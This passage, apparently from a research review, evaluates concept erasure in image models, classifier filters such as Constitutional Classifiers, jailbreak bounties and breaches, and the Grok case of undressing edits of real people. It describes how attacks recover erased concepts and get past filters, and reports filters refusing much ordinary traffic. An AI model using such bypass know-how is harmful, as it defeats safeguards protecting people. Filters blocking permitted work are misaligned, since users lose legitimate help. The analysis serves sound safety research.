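| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
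| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The erasure methods differ little when tested with ordinary prompts but clearly when tested with learned embeddings. UCE and ESD seem to make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent and Task Vector seem to come closest to removing it. Gradient ascent directly makes pictures of the concept less likely. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Both also damaged other concepts more than UCE and ESD did.

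Some of these tests may overstate how much of a concept the erased models retain. In the fourth column, the original model carries out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model carries out the rest. The early steps set the coarse structure, so part of the concept may already be there when the erased model starts. For the last column, the researchers generated several pictures with different amounts of extra noise and kept the one closest to the concept, so some of the increase over ordinary prompts may come from the extra attempts. They also had the models fill in a missing part of a picture. After every erasure, the classifier recognized the concept in more than 60 percent of the results, but its input also included the intact part of the picture.

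STEREO appears to remove concepts in most of these tests, but not in a later one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve erasure methods in *TINA+*, using starting noise and an empty prompt. They had full access to the weights and used a more accurate conversion than M-ErasureBench. With STEREO, none of five text-based attacks recovered any of three erased celebrities, but their TINA+ attack recovered them in 46 to 94 percent of attempts. For nudity, TINA+ averaged 92 percent success across eight methods, compared with 57 percent for the best text-based attack.

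However, the starting noise comes from a picture that already contains the concept, so recreating that picture does not by itself prove that the model retains the concept. Xiang and colleagues showed this with a network that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The standard conversion from picture to noise, the kind M-ErasureBench uses, still "recovered" Van Gogh's style 48 percent of the time and Taylor Swift's face 86 percent of the time. The high M-ErasureBench rates for starting noise show that an erased model can return the object in an editing program, but they are much weaker evidence that the model itself retains the object.

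TINA+ adds a check against such false recoveries. As noise replaces a picture made of D numbers, the sum of their squares should on average be:

α × (sum of squares for the clean picture) + (1 − α) × D

Here α falls from 1 for a clean picture to near 0 for pure noise. In the random network, the sum fell far below this value. TINA+ penalizes this shortfall. The penalty reduced both false recovery rates to zero, while recovery rates on the erased models remained high.

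This is a better test, but a random network is an extreme control because it can't draw at all, whereas an erased model can still draw faces, brushstrokes and most objects. A more informative control would be a model trained on ordinary pictures but never on the concept. If that model recreated the pictures equally well, the recovery would reflect general drawing ability. If the erased model did much better, or relearned the concept from fewer examples, it must have kept something specific to the concept. The return of nudity after fine-tuning on harmless pictures already suggests this, since those pictures could hardly have taught the model to draw it.

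### Erasing the route without text

The same group then tried to close the route that TINA+ had exposed. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, begin with pictures that contain the concept and use automated editing to make versions without it. The editing turns a Van Gogh-style picture into a realistic one, replaces a celebrity's face or adds clothing. The method used 1,000 pairs of pictures for Van Gogh's style, 50 for Taylor Swift and 109 for nudity. For each pair, a program adds noise to the original:

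noisy picture = a × original + σ × noise

It then trains the model to predict the following as the noise:

target = (noisy picture − a × edited version) / σ

Subtracting this prediction leads to the edited version instead of the original. The model learns it both with the original prompt and with an empty one. A further term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model. For Van Gogh's style, the researchers tested each part separately:

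| Training | Recovery by TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 76% | 14.0 |
| With the prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With an empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with the further term | 0% | 14.7 |

After training with only the prompt, the erased concept could be recovered from starting noise almost as often as in the unerased model. Adding the empty prompt to training prevented this. This comparison is the clearest evidence for why erasure methods fail on starting noise.

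Six text-based attacks also failed to recover Van Gogh's style from VisualErase. With 50 test cases per attack, the true success rate for each could still be as high as about 6 percent. For Taylor Swift, the highest success rate was 8 percent, although the researchers found no likeness in the outputs from text-based attacks that the face detector had counted as successes. For nudity, the only success was one picture from a text-based attack, a rate of 0.1 percent. Erasing nudity raised the FID from 14.0 to 15.5. Training used no attacks and took 14 minutes for Van Gogh's style, about half as long as STEREO.

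The measured recovery rate for nudity also depends heavily on the judge. The *TINA+* paper reported 97 percent recovery from STEREO using an automated detector. In *VisualErase*, Xiang and colleagues found that this detector often flags pictures that are censored or not explicit, so they switched to a model that interprets the whole picture. With that judge, the rate for STEREO under TINA+ fell to 47.5 percent. But the unerased model scored only 42.4 percent, so STEREO still offered no protection against this attack.

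VisualErase leaves open whether erasure can remove a concept. It shows that a model can keep its general picture quality and still fail to recreate the erased concept from starting noise, so TINA+ does not succeed against every capable image model. But VisualErase's training redirects the route that TINA+ tests, and may have blocked that route without removing the underlying ability. In some nudity tests, the model blurred the explicit part of the body, which suggests that it still represented where that part belonged. None of the seven attacks was designed against VisualErase, and the main experiments include no further training and no test of closely related concepts, such as other painters.

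### Older and newer models

Nearly all these rates come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Researchers in this area still often use it because its weights are public and many erased versions already exist for comparison. Li and colleagues also used version 2.1, released later the same year.

There is less evidence from newer designs. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image model built on a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50. This test covered only one concept and one erasure method, but it shows that the weakness is not limited to Stable Diffusion's older type of network.

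*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that erased versions of FLUX.1, a more capable open model from Black Forest Labs, also remain unsafe under attack. FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so erasure methods that edit those layers must be adapted to work on it. Chatthee and colleagues also applied their method to FLUX. FLUX.1 came out in 2024, and none of these experiments involved attacks on a leading commercial image model from 2026. The rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't replace such a test, but any model that can generate images without a prompt may have the same gap if its erasure training always includes a prompt.

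## Classifier filters in laboratory, public and deployed tests

A classifier filter checks a model's prompts or outputs and, unlike concept erasure in image models, doesn't change the model. Many services filter both prompts and outputs, because an innocent-looking prompt can still lead to a disallowed output. With text, an output filter can stop an answer partway through.

### Choosing the threshold

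A filter gives each item a score, for example from 0 to 1, and blocks everything above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With made-up but plausible error rates, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocked requests |
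|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 500 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4,995 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 29,970 | 97% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and blocks only 0.5 percent of harmless ones. But about five in six blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones.

Judging a filter requires knowing how many harmless requests it blocks, as well as how many harmful ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 24,975 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is more than about 620 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A developer might accept that trade-off for instructions on making weapons, but probably not for swearing.

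### Filters taught with a few hundred labels

Filters can also learn from very little feedback. Yoon and colleagues trained a small reward model on 20 labels and used it to reject pictures with faces, though it missed about one face in eight.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarizes a more practical case that Google Research reported in August 2025. To train a language model to recognize advertisements that break safety rules, the researchers replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 labels from experts, collected over five or six rounds. In each round, a model labeled a large pool of advertisements, and a program looked for groups where its "allowed" and "disallowed" labels overlapped. Experts judged only these confusing cases, and the researchers retrained the model on the experts' answers.

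This way of choosing examples gets more information from each label. An expert's answer provides about 0.08 bits on average when the model gives an advertisement a 99 percent chance of being acceptable, and one bit when the chance is 50 percent. Yoon and colleagues benefited from labeling in rounds for much the same reason.

The smaller set of labels raised agreement between the model and the experts by 55 to 65 percent on a model with 3.25 billion parameters. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

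κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and an expert agree on 95 percent of advertisements but would agree on 90 percent by chance, κ is 0.5. Correcting for chance matters because most advertisements break no rules, so a model that approved everything would agree with the experts most of the time.

Better agreement with experts does not show that the filter resists attack. The experts judged confusing cases from a pool of existing advertisements, while an attacker would design a new advertisement. The model might misclassify that advertisement with high confidence, in which case it would not be one of the confusing cases.

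Other filters for Google's advertisements rely on written descriptions or stored examples. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024) compare each image with human-checked descriptions of banned content, which removes the need for a large labeled set. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give a language model relevant examples along with each advertisement, which lets them act against a new kind of violation within days.

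### Learning a new attack from one example

Fast updates are also useful against attackers. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prompt filter can learn to stop a new kind of attack after a single example. They placed Meta's Llama Guard 2 in front of three language models and attacked the models with six known black-box methods. For each method, they took one successful attack and had a language model write 1,000 similar prompts on other harmful subjects. They then fine-tuned the filter on these prompts and harmless ones.

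Attack success fell by 99.6 percent on new prompts from the same methods, and by 93.6 percent on variants of those methods that were not in the filter's training data. The researchers adjusted the threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests at about the original level, so the drop did not come just from blocking more requests of every kind.

With one example per attack method, adding 1,000 machine-written prompts per method cut the attack success rate from about 12 percent to about 1.3 percent, averaged over familiar and unseen variants. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write fixed text patterns to block the attacks. These worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on unseen variants.

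Six examples were enough partly because Llama Guard 2 had already learned to recognize harmful requests from a much larger dataset. Similarly, the single refusal that repaired weakened language models built on extensive earlier training. The refusal rate may also be unrealistically low. The harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues suspect helped.

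The researchers chose the unseen variants themselves, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained filter. This kind of defense also requires someone to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to harms that take many requests than to those where a single output does serious damage.

### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers require even fewer human labels but far more machine-written data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a list of rules describing permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with obtaining controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate and reword this text, add known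 attacks and generate new attacks. The researchers then train one filter for prompts and another for outputs, using a large supply of ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

The output filter estimates after every token how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. One estimate above the threshold is enough to stop the answer, so the score that matters after t tokens is the highest so far:

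score = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t)

Training starts with the separate estimates, which is more stable, and gradually shifts to this maximum.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an attack method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six.

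However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Few people would use a service that refused so often, so the result mainly shows what a very strict threshold can achieve.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random sample of the participants' prompts on the model with different safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
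| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and prompt filter | 2% |
| Safety training, prompt filter and output filter | 0.5% |

In this test, the filters did far more than safety training. But the sample was unusual because the participants had often changed their questions so much to get past the filters that even the unprotected model seldom gave a harmful answer. The comparison also covers only one model and one group of subjects, so it doesn't apply to all safety training.

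A second version used a smaller model for the filters and a longer list of permitted content. On 5,681 automated attacks about chemical weapons that used methods left out of its training, it reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. If they used the same attacks to choose the thresholds and to measure the success rate, the 4.4 percent is somewhat too low. The test included no attacks designed against this version.

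### Why a universal jailbreak is the target

A success rate of 4.4 percent may seem high for weapons information, since an attacker can try again. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs a correct, detailed answer for each. In a simple illustration, they give an attacker a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers for all of N steps is:

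0.6^N

For ten steps, this is about 0.6 percent. The real chance could be much higher, because an attack that works for one step will often work for others. This is why the researchers focus on universal jailbreaks.

The argument doesn't apply to most image restrictions. A single sexual picture of a real person does harm without any further steps. A filter that lets through 4.4 percent of such requests would fail against a user who tries a few dozen times, even if no method of bypassing it works reliably.

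### A cheaper successor

Attackers found ways to hide harmful content from filters that examined the prompt and the output separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore combined the two in an exchange filter, which judges the output together with the prompt. It cost 50 percent more to run, so they tried placing a cheaper filter in front of it. If the first filter costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes a share e of the traffic to the second, the average cost is:

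c₁ + e × c₂

At first, their screening filter used about a third as much compute as the second filter and passed on about 10 percent of the traffic, for a total of 0.43 c₂. In the final version, they replaced it with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the language model has already calculated. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passed on 5.5 percent of the traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055 c₂, roughly an eighth as much.

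The probe also improves accuracy, because its errors differ more from the large filter's than two ordinary filters' errors differ from each other. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

A probe and a separate filter use different information even when they learn from the same examples, whereas Yoon and colleagues' five reward models were similar to one another.

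Anthropic paid people to attack each version. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Filter system | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
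| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then exchange filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

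Costs clearly fell, but it is less certain that security improved. If testers had found high-risk attacks on the last system at the same rate as on the first, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different language models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the first generation, based on the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with the first system in the newer tests, which refused 0.073 percent. The 0.05 percent counts everything the filter flagged, including any harmful requests, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

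According to the same table, the prototype filters refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic, and no one found a universal jailbreak against them. When similar later filters refused only 0.073 percent, four of the 13 high-risk attacks got answers to all eight questions. The later filters also used a smaller model, so the looser threshold may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Later breaches

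Attackers can keep working after a bounty program ends. According to Anthropic, an earlier challenge had already produced one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the system that used a small filter before the exchange filter, and that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

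In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports getting past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's prompt filter for GPT-5 with only black-box access. Both companies then added countermeasures. The institute recommends that services also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that checks each exchange separately can't detect a long series of attempts.

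The filters still have some value despite these breaches. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the same institute, Davies (2025) reported that testers had broken the safeguards of every leading model they tried, but that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The difference fits the way companies concentrate their filters on a few dangerous subjects. A service with a strong weapons filter may have much weaker protection against everything else.

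### A filter in public use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with filters for cybersecurity and biology. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government restricted exports of the model because of a reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

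According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's filter and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker public models could do the same. It had set the filter to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and says the bypass let through only requests within that margin. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

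Anthropic retrained the filter, which then blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned on July 1. Peng and colleagues had tested this kind of rapid response two years earlier, and their experiment suggests that the filter would be less effective against variants of the technique. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

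A wide safety margin can greatly affect some users even when its average effect is small. *Constitutional Classifiers* noted earlier that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. A scientist would therefore encounter far more refusals than an average customer.

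*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a change to the biology filter in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85 percent. That is a great improvement for users, but its effect on safety depends on how many more harmful requests the new filter misses. Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, again reports a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cybersecurity skills. It also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. How much that lack of evidence means depends on how hard people have looked, which a system card's readers usually can't judge.

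### Stable Diffusion's filter and downloaded models

One of the first widely used image filters came with Stable Diffusion in 2022. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), researchers found it easy to produce disturbing pictures that the filter did not block. The developers had documented the filter poorly, so the researchers had to work out its rules from the software. It was designed to block sexual content but not violence or gore.

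A user who wanted violent pictures therefore didn't need to attack the filter. Better accuracy on sexual pictures would not have fixed this gap in coverage. The finding is weak evidence about the filters in current image services, which may cover more categories and use much stronger classifiers. It does show why a tester should check what a filter is supposed to block before measuring how well it does so.

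Stable Diffusion's filter was also a separate program from the image model, so anyone who ran the model on their own computer could leave the filter out, however accurate it was.

The same separation is an advantage for a hosted service, which runs both programs itself. If a customer fine-tunes the language model through the service, the separate filter keeps its own weights and can still work. A probe is less independent because it relies on the activations of the fine-tuned model. The service can also replace a filter for all users at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026, whereas a developer cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

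Davies reports that models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of filters, because the models and their safety training also differ. But one would expect such a gap if filters provide much of the protection on closed services.

### The Grok image-editing case

A hosted service can still fail on a large scale. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that simple text prompts were enough to undress people in the pictures, including children, and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

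The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on January 12. Two days later, xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users, according to the Reuters report *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026). *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the measures against editing real people into revealing clothing applied only in places where such images are illegal. xAI therefore chose to exempt other places, and users there would not have had to defeat any safeguard to make these images.

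The case is strong evidence that the safeguards in use at the time did not stop ordinary requests. In a laboratory test, by contrast, a skilled attacker may find a weakness that few users would ever discover. The case also shows the scale of the harm, which an attack success rate does not measure.

But calculating a success rate from the 23,000 abusive images requires knowing how many times users tried to make them. If users made 50,000 such requests, 46 percent succeeded, which would suggest that there was hardly any restriction. If they made 5 million, less than 0.5 percent succeeded, which would be better than many of the laboratory results for image models.

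Samples of published pictures have the same limitation. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images. This is a share of the pictures Grok produced, so it does not account for requests Grok refused. It is also not a rate of violations, because some of those pictures may have been lawful and made with consent.

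The public record also contains little evidence of which safeguard failed. Grok may have had no filter for this kind of edit, one with a very high threshold, or one that users learned to avoid. Each problem would need a different fix, and each would provide little evidence of how a well-designed filter would perform on another service.

The effect of the January measures is just as hard to measure. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported in June that explicit pictures were still available on Grok's platform. The pictures may predate the measures, so their availability alone does not prove that the new restrictions failed. In July, UK MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Ofcom was still publishing updates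 on its investigation in October.

Regulators could learn much more from the service's own records. They could calculate the two rates that researchers report for laboratory filters if they had the number of requests to undress someone, the share that Grok refused before and after January 14, and a sample of harmless edits that it wrongly blocked.

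## Image safeguards compared under the same attacks

Attack success rates from separate papers are not comparable, so they can't be used to rank image safeguards. For example, in the AEGIS experiments, the black-box attack Ring-A-Bell got Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce nudity 69.7 percent of the time with the concept erasure method ESD applied. For the same model, safeguard and attack, *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) measured 23.2 percent, and *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured 21 percent. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.1 to 5.3 percent with three versions of the attack's prompts.

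The attack succeeded against the unprotected model 81 to 93 percent of the time in all four papers, so differences in that model cannot explain the gap. The groups probably used different copies of ESD, since researchers have to train their own or download one of several variants. They also used different automated checks to decide which pictures were unsafe. Choi and colleagues used NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, with a cutoff of 0.6. Meng and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.7 but also counted pictures flagged by Q16, a classifier for a wider range of inappropriate images. In one of their tests, the automated checks flagged 9 percent of the pictures, but a manual check found none that was unsafe.

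Experiments that use the same named attack can give the attacker different levels of access. The white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD 73.2 percent of the time in the AEGIS experiments. Choi and colleagues measured 29.6 percent and Zhang and colleagues 14.8 percent, but both reused prompts that the attack had produced earlier, which makes no use of the weights of the safeguard being tested.

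The base model and the preparation of the attack also affect success rates. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against unprotected Flux 93.7 percent of the time in the *DiSCO* experiments, but only 28.4 percent in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026). The two groups appear to have used different versions of Flux and adapted the attack differently. Even if a safeguard halved the rate in the first study, that rate would still be higher than the one for the unprotected model in the second.

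Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, but they have their own bias. The researchers are always introducing one of the methods, so they have more reason to tune it than the others.

### Fourteen safeguards on one model

Choi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 14 safeguards (three of them settings of one method) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows attack success rates for nudity against eight of them. The FID here compares ordinary pictures made with each safeguard to those from the unprotected model. It measures how much the safeguard changes ordinary pictures, so it is not comparable with the FIDs in earlier sections.

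| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| ESD (weights) | 4.2% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 53.4 |
| UCE (weights) | 15.8% | 29.8% | 12.0% | 36.4% | 63.3 |
| MACE (weights) | 14.7% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 67.5 |
| SLD, strongest setting (guidance) | 68.5% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 62.6 |
| SAFREE (guidance) | 36.8% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 55.8 |
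| STG (guidance) | 27.4% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 65.4 |
| Negative prompting (guidance) | 16.8% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| CRG (guidance) | 2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

The safeguards rank differently under different attacks. ESD did much better than UCE against Ring-A-Bell but much worse against UnlearnDiffAtk, so testing with only one attack can lead to choosing the wrong safeguard. Whether the restriction is in the weights or in the guidance doesn't determine robustness either, since the guidance methods had both the best and the worst results.

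STG, the method by Na and colleagues, steers image generation using a separate network's score, as censored sampling does. Of the methods in this table, it is therefore the most similar to a restriction learned from a small amount of human feedback. It let through 27 to 58 percent of the attacks.

CRG, the researchers' own method, refines negative prompting, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the unwanted concept's direction at every step. CRG first estimates how strongly the concept is present, using the image model's own noise predictions, and acts only if the estimate P exceeds a threshold τ:

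new noise estimate = ε(x, prompt) − λ × (P − τ) / (k‖d‖²) × d

Here d is the difference between the noise the model predicts for the unwanted concept and for an empty prompt, and λ and k are constants. Most ordinary pictures stay below the threshold, which explains the low FID. CRG needs only a short list of words for the concept, not labels. It was weaker against violence, where Ring-A-Bell still succeeded 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 96 to 99 percent on the unprotected model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may get past CRG.

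### Newer image models

Kumar and colleagues compared safeguards on models released in 2024 and later, in which the text encoder's output passes through a narrow layer before it reaches the image generator. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a network that imitates it using a large set of features, only 32 of which can be active at once. A program finds the features that respond to the words for an unwanted concept and redirects them to give the same output as an empty prompt. The network learns from many thousands of prompts without human safety labels.

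The table shows Ring-A-Bell's success rate on four models. LocoEdit, like UCE, edits the links between text and picture.

| Model | Unprotected | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 58.08% | 57.36% | 43.44% | 25.21% |
| Flux | 28.43% | 26.32% | 24.45% | 15.62% |
| Infinity-2B | 36.46% | 24.67% | 25.31% | 21.23% |
| Infinity-8B | 56.34% | 22.61% | 24.43% | 19.78% |

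BLOCK had the lowest rate on every model, but its lead varied widely. LocoEdit was almost useless on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but came within three points of BLOCK on Infinity-8B. LocoEdit's usual way of choosing which layers to edit does not work on Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux, so Kumar and colleagues used another, which may have put LocoEdit at a disadvantage on those two models.

With BLOCK, one attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 still succeeded a quarter of the time, and three others succeeded 35 to 37 percent of the time. BLOCK had little effect on image quality. When used to remove nudity from Flux, it cut detections of exposed body parts from 605 to 153 and raised the FID from 21.3 to 22.8. UCE left 173 detections and raised the FID to 30.7.

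Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK as persistent even when an attacker has the weights, because the new layer is part of the model and the model cannot run without it. But the original versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are public, so anyone could copy the old layer back in, as they could with AdvUnlearn's text encoder. BLOCK offers more protection when a company releases only the edited model, though someone could still retrain the layer.

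### A separate network that corrects the picture

Meng and colleagues left the image model unchanged and trained a second network, SafePatch, to run beside it. SafePatch starts as a copy of part of the image model and adds a correction to each noise estimate. Its training data pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe picture that keeps the rest of the request, so the network learns to change only the unsafe part. It also trains on harmless pictures, which it should leave unchanged.

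| Safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell, violence | Ring-A-Bell, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 96% | 81% |
| SLD | 3% | 70% | 82% |
| InterpretDiffusion | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| ESD | 36% | 86% | 21% |
| SafeGen | 57% | 91% | 24% |
| SafePatch | 9% | 24% | 6% |

SafePatch did best against both forms of Ring-A-Bell. Meng and colleagues write that it also outperformed the other defenses against SneakyPrompt, which makes small changes to a prompt to evade filters, but SLD has the lower rate in their table. The comparison on violence is partly unfair to SafeGen, which its developers designed only for sexual content. SafePatch's rate for violence was four times its rate for nudity, and CRG also did worse on violence. Violence covers many kinds of picture, as did the "broken" bedrooms that were hardest to suppress with a few hundred labels.

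SafePatch did not measurably worsen ordinary pictures, with an FID of 24.9 compared with 25.2 without it. It does require extra computing for every picture and a good deal of human work. Programs made the training pairs and discarded most bad ones, but people then approved each remaining pair. The researchers tried sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and larger sets gave better protection. The smallest set is at the upper limit of what counts as a small amount of human feedback, though the attack results appear to come from a model trained on more pairs.

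### Rewriting prompts with 50 labeled pictures

DiSCO comes closest to a small feedback budget. For each image service, people label 25 of its pictures as safe and 25 as unsafe. When a detector later flags a picture, a language model extends the user's prompt by up to 12 tokens. At each token, a program makes quick drafts for several continuations and scores them:

score = ½ × average similarity to safe examples − ½ × average similarity to unsafe examples

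The similarities come from CLIP. After about 180 drafts, the service generates the final picture from the best extended prompt. This requires no access to the image model's weights.

Three people labeled each candidate example. They produced 562 fully labeled pictures for eight systems, or about 210 individual judgments per system. All three agreed on 81 percent of the pictures that nobody had marked as uncertain.

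Zhang and colleagues tested four unprotected models and four protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 against prompts from four attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 32.9 to 18.8 percent. It fell from 67.1 to 46.2 percent on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 11.7 to 4.8 percent on the version protected with ESD.

Much of this improvement may have little to do with the labels. In a separate test with 340 prompts that had produced unsafe pictures, adding random words and generating again left 73.2 percent unsafe, compared with 63.1 percent for DiSCO. Random words therefore account for about 27 of the 37 points gained, and the search guided by human labels accounts for the other 10.

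In the same test, the unsafe labels mattered most. Scoring drafts only by their distance from unsafe examples worked almost as well as the full method, while scoring them only by their similarity to safe examples did no better than random words. This agrees with the lettering experiment. More examples did not help, and a pool drawn from over 1,000 machine-labeled pictures left 63.4 percent unsafe.

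NudeNet both triggers DiSCO and scores the results, which favors the method. Unsafe pictures that NudeNet misses count as safe both before and after DiSCO is applied. A service that already runs NudeNet could instead block every picture it flags, and its attack success rate as measured by NudeNet would be zero. DiSCO gives the user a picture rather than a refusal. That picture takes 72 to 140 seconds to produce, depending on the model and hardware, and occasionally includes something irrelevant, such as a popular cartoon character. When the researchers applied DiSCO to ordinary prompts, the pictures matched their captions about 5 percent less well.

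### Preferences and rewards without human raters

Two other methods use the same kind of training as HERO and D3PO, but machines supply the judgments. For DUO, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make an unsafe picture, partly cover it with noise, and remove the noise again while steering away from the unsafe concept. The result is a safe picture with nearly the same composition. No person has to compare the two, because the procedure determines which one is preferable. Training then minimizes a loss of the same form as D3PO's, with prediction errors in place of probabilities:

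−log σ(−β[(E_safe − E_safe,ref) − (E_unsafe − E_unsafe,ref)])

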